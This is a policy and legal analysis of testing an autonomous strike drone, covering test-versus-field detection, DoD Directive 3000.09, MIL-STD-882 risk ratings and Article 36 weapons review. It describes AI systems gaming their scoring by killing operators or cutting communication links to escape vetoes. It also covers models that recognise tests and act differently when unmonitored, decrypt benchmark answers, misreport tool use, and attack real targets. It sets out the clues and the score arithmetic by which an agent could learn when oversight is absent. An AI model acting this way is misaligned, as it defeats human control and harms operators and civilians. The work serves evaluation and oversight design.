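A model can also mistake reality for a test. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. The testers had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but had connected them to the internet by mistake. In a separate incident at the AI Security Institute, Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had no part in the exercise. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, reran the situation in simulation and found that the model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where it acknowledged, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people.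 They advise evaluators to treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model's reasoning describes the situation as simulated.

### What is unknown about weapons

No one appears to have published measurements of how well a weapon's software can tell a trial from an operation. The percentages for language models come from text and code, so a reviewer can't apply them to a drone with a camera and a radar.

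Military simulators contain plenty of clues that a mission is a trial. Simulated terrain may repeat, sensor noise may be too regular, and every mission may start with the clock at zero. On a live range, the clues include test equipment on the aircraft and inert weapons. Trials designed to reveal whether an agent will attack its operator add more, such as an empty control station within range and an operator who vetoes seven sites out of ten. An agent that receives only positions and speeds will miss most of these clues, but a language model that reads mission orders could use nearly all of them.

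A drone trained by trial and error needs a reason to learn the difference, and its scoring can supply one. In the ten-site mission, obeying earns 60 points and attacking earns 90, unless testers notice the attack and void the score. Suppose testers monitor half of the training missions, and the drone can tell correctly in a fraction *a* of both monitored and unmonitored missions which sort it is in. If it attacks only when a mission looks unmonitored, it earns 60 points for a correct guess in a monitored mission and nothing for a wrong one. In an unmonitored mission, it earns 90 for a correct guess and 60 for a wrong one. Its average score is:

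½ × 60*a* + ½ × [90*a* + 60(1 − *a*)] = 30 + 45*a*

This exceeds 60 when *a* is greater than two-thirds. A drone that attacked in every mission would average only 45 points, so it can score higher by learning the clues, even if they aren't very reliable. Monitoring every training mission removes that incentive, but it wouldn't stop a language model from working out for itself that oversight is weaker in the field.

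### Withheld scenarios

The usual defence against training on the test is to keep some scenarios from the developer. Testers have to vary more than the weather and the map. Willison (2025) quotes a passage in which Anthropic declined to publish full results from one set of tests for Claude Haiku 4.5. The tests were many variants of three core scenarios, and the model had often remarked that it was being tested. A drone that has learned the pattern of the ten-site mission might similarly treat a hundred versions of it as one scenario.

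Withheld scenarios are expensive because testers have to keep replacing them. Once testers explain a failure in enough detail for the developer to fix it, the developer can train on that scenario.

Details of secret tests can also leak. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (2026) describes a test of finding obscure facts on the web, whose answers had spread through academic papers, blog posts and code repositories. In some cases the model recognised the test and decrypted its answers. Cam (2026), in *Models probably should not know so much about how we train*, proposes removing details of specific tests from the text that models learn from, though the argument is still mostly conceptual. A classified military scenario would be better protected than a public benchmark, but the Pentagon's test guidebooks are public, and a language model in a weapon may well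 have learned from them what testers look for.

### Testers outside the programme

A tester who doesn't answer to the programme has less reason to choose convenient conditions. In the Volkswagen case, outsiders did the testing cheaply. CAFEE says the university proposed a budget of about $193,662, with several options, and received about $69,387. CAFEE also credits serendipity, and says the California regulator "carried the torch" afterwards. Independent testers therefore need somebody with the authority to act on what they find.

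Independent testers may not get full access to the system they are testing. The AI Security Institute could read the full reasoning of the Anthropic models it tested but not that of GPT-5. A contractor could similarly refuse to give outside testers a drone's internal records or training code, so the contract would have to require access to both.

Test results can also be challenged because of who sponsored the test. After the same university tested two Fiat Chrysler diesel vehicles, the company's US arm complained that a law firm suing it appeared to have commissioned the work, Automotive Testing Technology International reported. It also disputed whether road results could be compared with those from the official laboratory procedures. The company had an interest in objecting, but testers can weaken such objections by publishing their method and agreeing in advance which field conditions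 they will compare with which trials.

### Trials built from operational records

Testers can make trials resemble the field by building them from records of real use. Williams and colleagues took real conversations with an earlier model, cut each one off after a user's message, and had the new model write the next reply. They counted the misbehaviour in those replies, used the counts to forecast rates after release, and checked the forecasts against real use.

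The method correctly predicted whether harmful content would become more or less frequent in 12 of the 13 cases where its frequency changed by at least half. The company's older tests, built from prompts chosen for their difficulty, were right in 7. In another kind of misbehaviour, the model used its web browser as a calculator while acting as though it had searched for something. The method predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times the forecast. Williams and colleagues attribute most of their largest errors to differences between the simulated and real environments.

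Testers could replay a recorded drone mission up to the moment of a veto, then let the new software take over in simulation and measure how realistic the continuation is. In a test on coding work, Williams and colleagues asked a model to pick the real continuation from a pair. At first it chose the simulated one only 11.6 per cent of the time. When the simulator had access to the original responses, the code as it stood at the time and other records, the figure rose to 49.5 per cent, about what guessing would give. A similar program could compare real and simulated sensor recordings from the drone. If the program can easily tell them apart, the drone may be able to as well, and even if it can't, the drone might use a clue that the program missed.

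The method needs a large supply of records, which a new weapon lacks. Armies may have thousands of hours of recorded surveillance flights but very few records of an operator vetoing a strike. Records from the last war may not match conditions in the next one. The method can also miss rare failures. Williams and colleagues note that replaying a million conversations would probably miss a catastrophe that happens once in ten million.

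### Comparing trial and field records

Once units start using the drone, testers can compare what it does with what it did in trials. The raw difference isn't enough to show that its behaviour has changed, because the field is harsher. Suppose the drone lost its link in 3 per cent of missions in trials, with or without vetoes, but in the field it loses the link in 5 per cent of missions without vetoes and 9 per cent of missions with them.

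Jamming and rough terrain could explain the rise from 3 to 5 per cent, since they affect both groups. The other 4 percentage points occur only in missions with vetoes and need a separate explanation, which may still be innocent. Testers assign vetoes at random, but real operators might veto more often in towns, where buildings block the radio. Analysts should compare missions over similar ground with similar jamming, though they will sometimes have too few such missions to reach a conclusion.

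The comparison also requires trial and field logs in the same format. If the trial log includes every second without contact but the field log includes only losses of contact longer than 30 seconds, testers can't compare them. They should therefore settle the format before the first trial and have the drone keep the same log in service.

### Monitoring after fielding

Monitoring has to continue because some failures will get past every trial. EPA's first notice to Volkswagen about software that cheated emissions tests covered cars going back to model year 2009, so the official test had been passing them for years. After discovering the software, EPA told manufacturers that it would add checks for such devices to its own testing, according to Fleet Maintenance's *EPA sends Notice of Violation of the Clean Air Act to Volkswagen*. Five years later, ICCT (2020) still listed undiscovered devices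 among the questions that needed more data from real driving.

More recently, OpenAI paused internal use of a model that worked on long tasks after incidents with it, and built new tests from the failures. Better results on those tests then coincided with safer behaviour in real use. A military could likewise withdraw a drone's permission to fire after an unexplained loss of contact, replay the mission and add it to the withheld set of tests.

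Monitoring in the field is harder for a weapon than for a chatbot. A drone may have to keep radio silence, and its records may be lost if an enemy shoots it down. Commanders will be reluctant to ground a useful weapon during a war because of a statistical anomaly. Monitoring can also only help prevent further attacks on operators, because the first attack in the field would be the first evidence of the problem. The recorder should run on every flight, in training, trials and operations, so that the drone can't tell from the recorder which one it is in.

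## Deciding under United States weapons policy whether the system may proceed

Someone has to decide whether the evidence from trials and field logs is good enough for the drone to proceed. For an American weapon, most of the rules are in Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). It lists what an autonomous weapon must be able to do and names the officials who must approve it.

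### Which version of the directive applies

The Pentagon first issued the directive in 2012, and the version of 25 January 2023 was still in force in March 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026). On 5 June 2026, President Trump signed *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which gave the Pentagon 90 days, until 3 September, to update the directive and ordered a further review every year. It is unclear whether the Pentagon has issued the update, so a reviewer should ask the department's policy office before relying on the 2023 text. The congressional defense committees should also know of any update, because a law requires the defense secretary to report any change in the directive to them within 30 days and explain the reasons.

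The 2023 requirements are still worth working through. The memorandum requires AI that is "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable", and it defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system and take corrective action. A drone that kills its operator or cuts its own link fails that definition, so a new directive that approved it would contradict the memorandum.

### Who reviews the weapon, and when

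Three officials must approve an autonomous weapon before formal development, and three must approve it again before fielding. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part both times. The third is the under secretary for research and engineering at the first review and the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment at the second. A working group that includes lawyers, testers and AI staff supports the officials.

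At the first review, officials can judge only a design and a set of plans. Among other things, they check that the design leaves room for human judgment and accounts for risks to people and things that are not targets, and that the plans include realistic tests. A bad scoring rule is easiest to fix at this stage. The directive does not mention training rewards, but it includes "target selection and engagement logic" among the things that should protect non-targets, so a reviewer could reasonably ask on that basis to see how the score is calculated.

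Before officials approve fielding, they must be shown that testers have assessed the weapon under realistic conditions and that the programme has a monitoring scheme in place. Fielding means operational use, not tests, exercises or experiments, so a team can fly the drone on a range without this second approval.

An approved weapon needs both reviews again if its algorithms, missions, surroundings or targets change so much that the old approval no longer covers them. The directive does not define how large a change must be, so people could disagree about whether a drone retrained with a new penalty is still the same weapon.

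### Whether the drone is exempt

Some weapons are exempt from the senior review, though they still need testing and a legal review. An operator-supervised weapon is exempt if it shoots down incoming missiles to protect a base or a crewed ship, or if it protects an uncrewed vehicle. Weapons that use only non-lethal, non-kinetic force against equipment, such as jammers, are also exempt. Hamilton's drone seeks out and destroys missile sites, so none of these exemptions applies.

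The other exemption is for semi-autonomous weapons, which engage only targets that an operator has selected. A drone that needs an operator's approval to strike might qualify, but one whose operator can only veto strikes does not, because the directive counts a weapon as autonomous even if an operator can override it. Telling the drone to attack missile sites does not count as selecting targets, because missile sites are a general class of target.

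This exemption depends on intention, because it covers a weapon with no mode in which it is "intended to function as an autonomous weapon system". If a drone learned to forge its operator's approvals without anyone intending it, the drone would still be classed as semi-autonomous and its developer would not need to submit it. Specification gaming is unintended by definition, so the designers' intentions are a poor basis for exempting a system that might do it.

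The line between semi-autonomous and autonomous weapons is already blurred in practice. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, describes weapons that are in service as semi-autonomous but could act with full autonomy if policy allowed it. *Defining Autonomy*, a 2026 paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, proposes widening the definition to include the software that combines sensor feeds, selects targets and decides when to strike. That would help when a language model plans the mission and a separate drone carries it out, because under the 2023 text a developer could submit the drone alone and argue that the planning software isn't a weapon system.

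### The requirements, applied to the two attacks

In the ten-site mission, killing the operator and destroying the tower break mostly the same requirements.

| Requirement | Killing the operator | Destroying the tower |
|---|---|---|
| Human judgment over the use of force | Broken | Broken |
| Performance as expected in realistic tests | Broken | Broken |
| Limits of time and place | Broken if the operator is outside the permitted area | Broken if the tower is outside the permitted area |
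| Stopping or asking when it cannot carry out the operator's intentions | Broken | Broken |
| Acceptably few and mild failures, including failures of communication | Broken | Broken |
| Ability to deactivate | Broken unless another operator can take over | Broken unless there is another link |

A developer could contest the first row. The weapon must allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but the Congressional Research Service explains that a person can exercise this judgment by deciding how, when, where and why to use the weapon, without controlling it manually. Human Rights Watch (2023) criticised the directive for leaving "appropriate" undefined. The developer might argue that the commander exercised enough judgment by launching the drone at ten known sites.

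That argument fails for this drone because the operator refused four of the sites and the drone bombed some of them anyway. It would work better for a drone whose operator had no veto and whose commander settled everything before take-off. So a weapon that nobody can stop in flight may, surprisingly, be easier to defend under this requirement than one whose operator has a veto that sometimes fails.

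The second row is simpler. The testers must analyse "unanticipated emergent behavior", and either attack is a clear example of it.

The limits of time and place plainly rule out an attack on the operator's station if it is 80 kilometres behind the front, but they don't protect a station that stands among the targets. The drone must also complete its engagements in line with what the commander and operator intend, or else stop or ask for more instructions. Once the tower is gone, the drone can't ask, so it has to stop. The wording leaves some room for a developer to argue that the duty to stop never arises, because the remaining sites lie inside the permitted area and time window. A programme should rule out that reading by stating in its own requirements that the drone must end the attack if it loses contact.

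The 2023 directive has no separate rule for lost communications. The Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09* (2012) had one for semi-autonomous weapons on uncrewed platforms. If the link degraded or failed, the weapon could not choose and attack targets that an operator had not already selected. That rule wouldn't have covered a drone whose operator can veto its strikes, but it addressed the right danger. The 2023 text mentions degraded communications only in its glossary, in a list of possible causes of failure.

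A reviewer can still count the tower attack as an unintended engagement, which is defined as the use of force against people or objects that commanders or operators did not intend as targets. The drone that kills its operator has nine weapons left for the sites. Even if it destroys all six permitted sites, its other three strikes hit sites the operator refused. Counting the operator, that makes four unintended engagements. Destroying the tower first also results in four, as does hiding behind a ridge. In the ridge case, all four are strikes on refused sites and the drone has attacked nobody on its own side, so a reviewer who looked only for attacks on friendly forces would miss it.

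Attacking the tower is probably a worse threat to deactivation than killing the operator. If one operator is killed, the link still works and a colleague at another station could shut the drone down. Destroying the tower prevents everyone who depends on it from doing so, however clear the shutdown procedure is. The developer cannot supply a backup on its own terms, because the White House memorandum tells agencies to ensure that no company can disable an AI system the forces depend on without the government's knowledge and approval. The government therefore has to control any emergency shutdown.

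Before the weapon is fielded, testers must also have shown that it can be reprogrammed fast enough to correct unintended behaviour. The trainers in the story corrected their drone quickly, but it then destroyed the tower. To guard against this, the Department of Defense directive requires new tests after a change to check that critical safety features still work. Those tests will help only if testers look for new ways the drone could silence the operator as well as the old one.

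### Whether such a drone would "certainly not pass"

Wood wrote in 2023 that a drone that fired on its operator for points during testing would "certainly not pass" this review. Shanahan was nearly as confident. Wood's claim is almost certainly right if the testers saw the attack and reported it, as in the case Wood describes, because three senior officials would be very unlikely to approve a weapon known to have done this.

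Strictly, though, the directive does not forbid it. Minimising failures means reducing unintended engagements "to acceptable levels while meeting mission objectives", and the directive does not specify an acceptable level. Wood points out that the directive calls for minimum thresholds of risk and reliability. It makes the under secretary for research and engineering responsible for overseeing them but does not set their values. If the drone attacked its operator once in 100,000 simulated missions, officials would have to judge whether that rate was acceptable.

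The larger weakness is the condition that the drone attacks during testing. The officials see only the test team's report, which will show no attack if the trials could not have revealed one or if the drone recognised that it was being tested.

In cases of urgent military need, any of the officials involved may also ask the deputy secretary of defense to waive the senior review and its checklist. The separate duties to test the weapon and review its legality remain. A drone with a waiver should therefore still go through trials, but the three officials would not have to examine the results. *Notification of Waivers Under Department of Defense Directive 3000.09*, part of the defence act Congress passed for fiscal year 2026, requires the secretary to notify Congress of waivers. Congress can then object, but notification doesn't replace the review.

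Outsiders can't tell whether the review has ever stopped a weapon, so its record is little help in judging Wood's confidence. Breaking Defense reported in 2023 that no weapon was then known to have needed the senior review, and raised waivers as one possible reason. Officials would not tell Human Rights Watch whether any weapon had been through it. DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) still described the department as disclosing little about how it applies the directive.

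### Ranking the risk under MIL-STD-882

The directive also requires programmes to follow MIL-STD-882E, the Pentagon's system safety standard, which was issued in 2012 and amended in 2023. Under the standard, programmes rate each hazard's severity and probability, then use a matrix to convert the two ratings into a risk level.

Severity depends on the worst outcome the hazard could credibly produce. The top category, catastrophic, covers a death, a permanent total disability, irreversible and significant environmental damage, or a loss of at least $10 million. A hazard that could credibly kill the operator is therefore catastrophic, the same category as one that could kill several people.

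Destroying the tower is catastrophic because the drone does it in order to bomb sites that the operator refused, and those strikes could kill someone. The operator perhaps refused because civilians or friendly troops were beside the sites. The tower is easier to misclassify because an unstaffed mast might cost $2 million, and that loss alone would be critical, one category lower. Hiding behind the ridge is also catastrophic for the same reason, although it damages nothing by itself.

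Probability is the chance that the mishap happens during the life of the item. The standard describes the levels in words and offers numbers as an example, which programmes may adapt. Suppose each drone flies 200 missions in its life, and let L be the chance that it kills its operator at some point. To show with 95 per cent confidence that L is below a given limit, testers need this many independent missions without an attack:

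n = 200 × ln 0.05 ÷ ln(1 − L)

The table applies the formula to the example levels, for a hazard that could kill.

| Probability level | Chance over the drone's life | Risk | Who may accept it | Clean missions needed to claim the level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent | 10% or more | High | The service's acquisition executive | None |
| Probable | 1% to 10% | High | The service's acquisition executive | About 5,700 |
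| Occasional | 0.1% to 1% | High | The service's acquisition executive | About 60,000 |
| Remote | One in a million to 0.1% | Serious | The program executive officer | About 600,000 |
| Improbable | Less than one in a million | Medium | The program manager | About 600 million |

A team that has flown 2,995 clean missions has ruled out an attack rate of 1 in 1,000 per mission. But a rate just below that still gives an 18 per cent chance of the drone killing its operator over 200 missions, so the team cannot yet rule out the "frequent" level. On trial evidence alone, the drone's risk remains high until the team has about 600,000 clean missions. The team could run these in a fast simulator, provided an attack would raise the score in those missions and the simulator is accurate enough to trust.

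The risk per drone understates the danger from cheap drones used in large numbers. If a drone flies only once, 2,995 missions without harm to the operator are enough to call the hazard remote. But an army that launches 10,000 such drones, each with a 1 in 1,000 chance of killing its operator, should expect about ten deaths. Testers should therefore also calculate the risk for the whole fleet.

The standard cautions against relying on probabilities for software, because past failures are a poor guide to new code. It has a second matrix that combines severity with how much control the software has. Software falls in the most demanding class if it could contribute to a death and people or safety devices have at most a limited chance to intervene. The programme must then analyse the requirements, architecture, design and code, and carry out thorough safety-specific tests. If it doesn't finish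 that work, it must record the software's contribution to the risk as high. This process suits hand-written software better than a neural network, whose code shows little of what it has learned.

Someone with the right authority must accept the risk before the programme exposes people to it, including in live trials. For high and serious risks, a representative of the future users must also agree, which is sensible here because those users include the operators whom the drone might kill. The drone needs both this acceptance and the senior review.

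The ten-site drone should not enter service on this evidence. If trials have shown either attack, its developers may keep working on it in simulation, but nobody should ask the three officials for fielding approval. Even if trials have shown neither attack, a reviewer has to check whether those trials could have revealed one.

### Testing and oversight in 2026

The Pentagon office that checks the quality of weapons trials has lost capacity. Under the directive, the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation oversees standards for realistic trials and judges whether the weapons under that office's oversight have met them. In May 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the office cut to 30 civilians, 15 military staff and one senior leader, roughly half its earlier government staff. Steckler warned about gutting the Pentagon's testing capacity in August 2026, after those cuts.

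Programmes also appear to follow the department's AI rules unevenly. Eisner (2026), in *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows*, describes an October report by the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress. Officials acknowledged that AI projects, including weapons, do not always follow the department's guidelines closely, and the projects surveyed included target recognition. A reviewer should therefore test a programme's claim that its drone is "governable", one of the ethical principles in Directive 3000.09. The principle includes the ability to shut down a system that misbehaves, which a trial can check.

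Meanwhile the Pentagon wants far more drones. On 30 September, Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command to bring the military's scattered drone efforts under one four-star headquarters. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reports that the command is due to begin operating by 1 October 2027. The Pentagon plans to name a commander by 7 January and to discuss new acquisition powers with Congress before the end of December. According to the memo, the secretary can delegate existing powers if Congress does not legislate. None of the milestones Vincent lists concerns testing, although a one-page memo would not necessarily cover it.

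Developers' own restrictions are becoming a weaker backup to the Pentagon's weapons review. Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* reports that the Pentagon adopted a policy requiring suppliers to accept "any lawful use" of their models. When Anthropic refused to drop safeguards against using its models in fully autonomous weapons, the Pentagon took coercive action against the company in February and March 2026. If suppliers can no longer rule out such uses, more depends on the Pentagon's own review.

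### Faster fielding or stricter review

Supporters of fielding autonomous weapons quickly have a serious argument. In its memorandum, the White House blames earlier administrations for undue bureaucracy and warns that rivals are deploying these weapons with little regard for human oversight. Oliverio (2026) reports in *Hegseth announces new four-star command for autonomous warfare* that the new command is meant to fix an acquisition system that cannot keep up with the technology. Jamming strengthens the case, because it may make a drone useless if the drone needs constant contact with its operator. In a 2018 paper, the US government also argued that automated targeting can hit military objectives more accurately, with less risk to civilians.

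Some of the delay may come from misunderstanding. A former official whose Pentagon office rewrote the directive argues in War on the Rocks that many people in the department wrongly believed it banned autonomous weapons. Correcting that belief would save time without removing any tests.

The main case for caution came from Senator Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat and Marine veteran. In a letter to Hegseth, Gallego (2026) asked what would offset the risks if the new directive shortened testing or limited operators' judgment over the use of force. He warned of friendly fire, and of allies closing their bases and airspace to American forces after an accident. An enemy might even provoke such an accident. This danger is very real for a drone whose operator can veto its strikes. An enemy who learned that the drone treats silence as permission could jam the link and let it bomb targets the operator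 had refused.

Other critics want Congress to settle the matter in law. O'Shaughnessy and Oyer (2026) report in *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’* that Senator Mark Kelly added a provision to the annual defence bill to ensure that humans keep authority over lethal force. The Center for American Progress' *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* calls for strong safeguards in the fiscal year 2027 bill. A statute would last longer than a directive, which the Pentagon can rewrite and now has to reconsider every year, but it would also be slower to correct if its wording were wrong.

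The two sides disagree less about this drone than they seem to. Simulated missions are quick, and a programme with enough computers can fly 600,000 of them in a short time. Building a simulator with a realistic operator, explaining each lost link and checking the results against live flights take longer and need skilled staff. The White House memorandum provides for some of this by ordering standard methods for testing national security AI within 120 days and planning a test range, if Congress funds it. Cutting test staff while ordering more drones works against both speed and proper testing, because a programme without enough testers will either wait for them or field weapons that nobody has properly examined.

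## Deciding whether the system passes a legal weapons review

Directive 3000.09 also requires a legal review, separate from the senior officials' approval. Reviewers, usually military lawyers, decide whether armed forces could use the weapon without breaking international law. The law of armed conflict contains little about soldiers harmed by their own side's weapons, so a reviewer has firmer grounds to fail the drone for striking the refused sites than for killing its operator.

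### What Article 36 requires, and of whom

The duty to review comes mainly from Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. A state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon must determine whether using it would "in some or all circumstances" break international law that applies to that state. The duty also covers new means and methods of warfare, such as software that picks targets or the use of drones in swarms.

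Buchan (2026) explains in *Artificial Intelligence and the Article 36 Legal Review* that the duty to review a weapon begins as soon as a state studies it, although an early review can be brief. A state that buys a weapon must carry out its own review rather than rely on the seller's or another government's. An air force that bought the ten-site drone would therefore need to see the drone's scoring rule and trial records.

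More than 170 states are parties to the protocol, but outsiders know of fewer than 20 countries that review new weapons, according to a 2019 count that Buchan quotes. Many parties are probably in breach. Governments usually keep their reviews secret, though, so more countries may be doing them.

The United States and Israel are not parties, yet both carry out reviews. The United States does so as a matter of policy and denies that Article 36 is customary law, meaning law that binds states because they generally follow it and accept it as an obligation. Israel calls legal reviews the best way to ensure that it uses only lawful weapons, but does not call them a duty. Buchan argues that every state still has a narrower obligation, because the Geneva Conventions require states to ensure respect for the law of armed conflict, and a state can hardly do that if it fields weapons without checking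 them.

The Lieber Institute's *Legal Reviews of Autonomous Weapons at the Tactical Edge*, by two US Army officers, lists the three questions in an American review: whether the weapon is designed to cause unnecessary suffering, whether it is inherently indiscriminate, and whether it belongs to a prohibited category. Lawyers then consider what restrictions the weapon's use might need. None of these questions mentions the people who operate the weapon.

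Buchan treats Israel's Iron Dome air defence as a single weapon system, because an unbroken chain leads from identifying a target to engaging it. By the same reasoning, a legal review of the drone would include any separate software that chooses its targets.

### Clearance, conditions or refusal

A reviewer can clear a weapon, clear it with conditions or refuse it. As an example of clearance with conditions, Buchan imagines an uncrewed vehicle with a machine gun. Tests show that it tells combatants from civilians accurately at low speed, on stable ground and in good weather, but does much worse at high speed on rough ground in bad weather. The reviewer can approve it and give commanders a checklist of when to use it.

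Buchan suggests stricter conditions if technical experts cannot convince the reviewer that an AI weapon is explainable, predictable and secure. The reviewer might limit the weapon to defence, restrict it to stable and predictable surroundings, or require direct human control at all times. If such measures are impossible or inadequate, the reviewer may have to reject the weapon.

Direct human control is a poor condition of approval for the ten-site drone, because it fails as soon as the drone kills the operator or flies behind a ridge. A checklist has a similar weakness, because a commander can follow every item before launch and the drone can still cut the link an hour later. Any condition has to hold whatever the drone does in flight. The air force could, for instance, send the drone only on missions that would be lawful even if no operator could veto a strike.

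### Whether the law protects the operator

The main rules on targeting apply to "attacks", which Article 49 of the protocol defines as "acts of violence against the adversary, whether in offence or in defence". The operator is on the drone's own side, so the strike that kills the operator is not an attack on the ordinary meaning of those words.

Even if it were, the rules on distinction, proportionality and precautions would not help an operator in uniform, because they protect civilians. A commander judging whether a strike is proportionate weighs the expected harm to civilians against the military advantage, and does not count harm to soldiers on either side. The rule against unnecessary suffering does protect soldiers, but it concerns weapons that injure people more cruelly than their military purpose requires, and an ordinary missile is not such a weapon just because it hits the wrong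 person.

International courts have disagreed about whether the laws of war protect fighters from their own side. In 2009, trial judges at the Special Court for Sierra Leone held that the law does not protect members of an armed group from violence by their own forces. In 2017, in the case of the Congolese rebel commander Bosco Ntaganda, appeals judges at the International Criminal Court rejected such a general rule and held that rape and sexual slavery can be war crimes even when the victims belong to the perpetrator's own group.

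Both cases concerned people who abused others in their power. The Ntaganda ruling would be hard to extend to a drone that kills its operator because of a badly chosen score, since nobody intended the death. A lawyer could still argue for extending it, but a reviewer who refuses the drone on this ground alone is relying on a weak argument.

The communication tower has no better protection if it belongs to the drone's own military.

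### The strikes on refused sites

However the drone silences its operator, it then destroys at least three of the four refused sites. Suppose the operator refused two of them because families had moved in beside the launchers and the expected harm to those families was excessive. The drone must therefore hit at least one of those two. Its strikes on the refused sites are violence against the adversary, so the targeting rules apply to them in full.

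Article 51 prohibits indiscriminate attacks, including those with a weapon that "cannot be directed at a specific military objective". This rule is hard to apply to the drone, which finds missile sites and hits them accurately. An enemy missile site is normally a military objective, even if the operator has refused permission to strike it. A reviewer might argue that a weapon is directed only if a person directs it, but the wording is mainly about what the weapon can hit.

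The argument is stronger if the operator is there to correct the drone's mistakes. Suppose the drone sometimes mistakes irrigation pipes on a farm for a missile launcher, and the operator catches the error and refuses the strike. The drone can tell farms from missile sites only with the operator's help, so once it has escaped the operator's veto it may well be indiscriminate. A reviewer should therefore ask testers how accurate the drone is without its operator.

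Article 51 also covers weapons whose effects a user cannot limit as the protocol requires. In *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law*, a study for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, Boulanin, Bruun and Goussac (2021) conclude that it would be unlawful to use an autonomous weapon whose operation, behaviour and effects cannot be limited in line with distinction, proportionality and precautions. They conclude that it would "most likely" be unlawful to use one whose behaviour nobody can sufficiently foresee.

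The drone fits the description of a weapon that its users can't limit, because the veto was how they limited it. A developer might object that the blast from each missile is well understood, and that this part of Article 51 was meant for effects that spread out of control, such as disease. Boulanin and colleagues report that states dispute how existing law limits autonomous weapons. The objection doesn't apply to the next ground, which concerns the veto itself.

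Under Article 57, those responsible must cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not military or that the expected harm to civilians would be excessive. In the ten-site mission, the operator does this by vetoing the strike. If the drone evades the veto, the operator may know that a strike has become unlawful but be unable to stop it.

The article does not require every weapon to be recallable. Nobody can call back an artillery shell, but artillery is lawful because commanders can judge the target just before they fire. A drone that flies for an hour between ten sites leaves more time for the facts to change, so its commander can rely less on what was known at launch.

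Gaming also makes the failure worse than an ordinary fault. A radio that fails at random one per cent of the time loses about one veto in a hundred, but a drone that has learned to drop its link after a refusal could lose nearly all of them, including those the law required the operator to give.

A reviewer could therefore rule out every mission in which lawful conduct might depend on a veto in flight. That would exclude the ten-site mission but allow some others, such as a short flight against a launcher in empty desert that a scout has just checked. On such a flight, a drone that defeats its veto is legally no worse than a missile that never had one. Article 57 thus supports restricting the drone to these missions more clearly than it supports a complete ban, although few useful missions may remain.

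The United States is not bound by Articles 51 and 57 as treaty law, but it accepts distinction and proportionality as customary law. An American reviewer can therefore reach much the same result without the protocol.

### Civilian operators and bystanders

Article 49 remains an obstacle if a civilian contractor replaces the uniformed operator, because the contractor is also on the drone's own side. A contractor who decides which sites the drone may strike is also probably taking a direct part in hostilities, and so loses protection from enemy attack while doing the job.

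Bystanders have a better claim to legal protection. If the drone fires at a control station in a town behind its own lines, it may kill people in the houses next door. Article 51 gives civilians general protection against dangers from "military operations", a broader term than "attacks", and Article 57 requires constant care to spare them during such operations. Neither provision is limited to the enemy's civilians. A reviewer can reasonably object to the drone on this basis, although lawyers disagree about how much the duty of constant care requires in practice.

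Civilians at the missile sites have the strongest claim to legal protection, because the strike there is plainly an attack on the adversary and the proportionality rule covers them whatever their nationality.

### Deaths during peacetime trials

Most of the law of armed conflict does not apply on a test range in peacetime, but Article 36 does. Buchan notes that an Article 36 review must cover every rule of international law that binds the state, including human rights law. The right to life belongs to everyone, so it protects the operator in a way that the targeting rules do not.

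The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, to which the United States is a party, prohibits arbitrary deprivation of life. In 2018 the UN Human Rights Committee, which monitors the covenant, said in General Comment 36 that states should not develop autonomous weapons and put them into operation, in war or peace, unless they have established that the weapons' use conforms with the right to life. The committee's comments carry weight but do not bind governments. The United States disputes that the covenant applies outside its territory, but that objection would not cover trials at a range in Florida.

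A trial team that has seen the drone attack a simulated operator therefore has a legal reason, as well as a moral one, not to put a real person within the drone's reach. The team could still run a trial with an empty decoy station.

Domestic law varies more. In 2003 a British tank in Iraq fired on another by mistake and killed two of its crew. Survivors and a dead soldier's family argued that the Ministry of Defence should have supplied better recognition equipment and training. In *Smith v Ministry of Defence* (2013), the UK Supreme Court allowed their negligence claims to go ahead, along with right-to-life claims over soldiers killed in lightly armoured vehicles. The court did not decide whether the ministry was at fault, but the judgment means that a British programme would face a serious legal risk if a known defect in the drone caused a death.

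American service members have weaker remedies. Since *Feres v. United States* (1950), courts have barred them from suing the federal government over injuries incident to their service. The 1980 executive order on safety in federal workplaces excludes military personnel and uniquely military equipment. For a uniformed American operator, the Pentagon's own safety rules matter more than the courts. In any case, a system can't fail an Article 36 review for breaching domestic safety law, because the review covers only international law.

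### Whether gaming in simulation is enough

Reviewers assess the normal or expected use of a weapon, not its possible misuse. Once an attack on the operator has appeared in simulation, it is a foreseeable result of expected use, because the operator is supposed to switch the drone on and refuse some of its targets. If nobody has seen the attack or had reason to predict it, a developer may have a fair case for calling it a malfunction that falls outside expected use.

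A credible simulation of the drone evading its vetoes is enough for the reviewer to withhold clearance for the ten-site mission, without waiting for a real strike. The duty to review applies during development, when simulated results may be the only results available, and Buchan includes computer modelling in the evidence that reviewers must understand.

A simulation in which the drone harms its operator does not prove that the drone would be unlawful everywhere. The simulated drone may have been able to do things the real one cannot, such as fire at friendly positions with its geofence switched off. The reviewer would then also need the results of missions with the geofence on.

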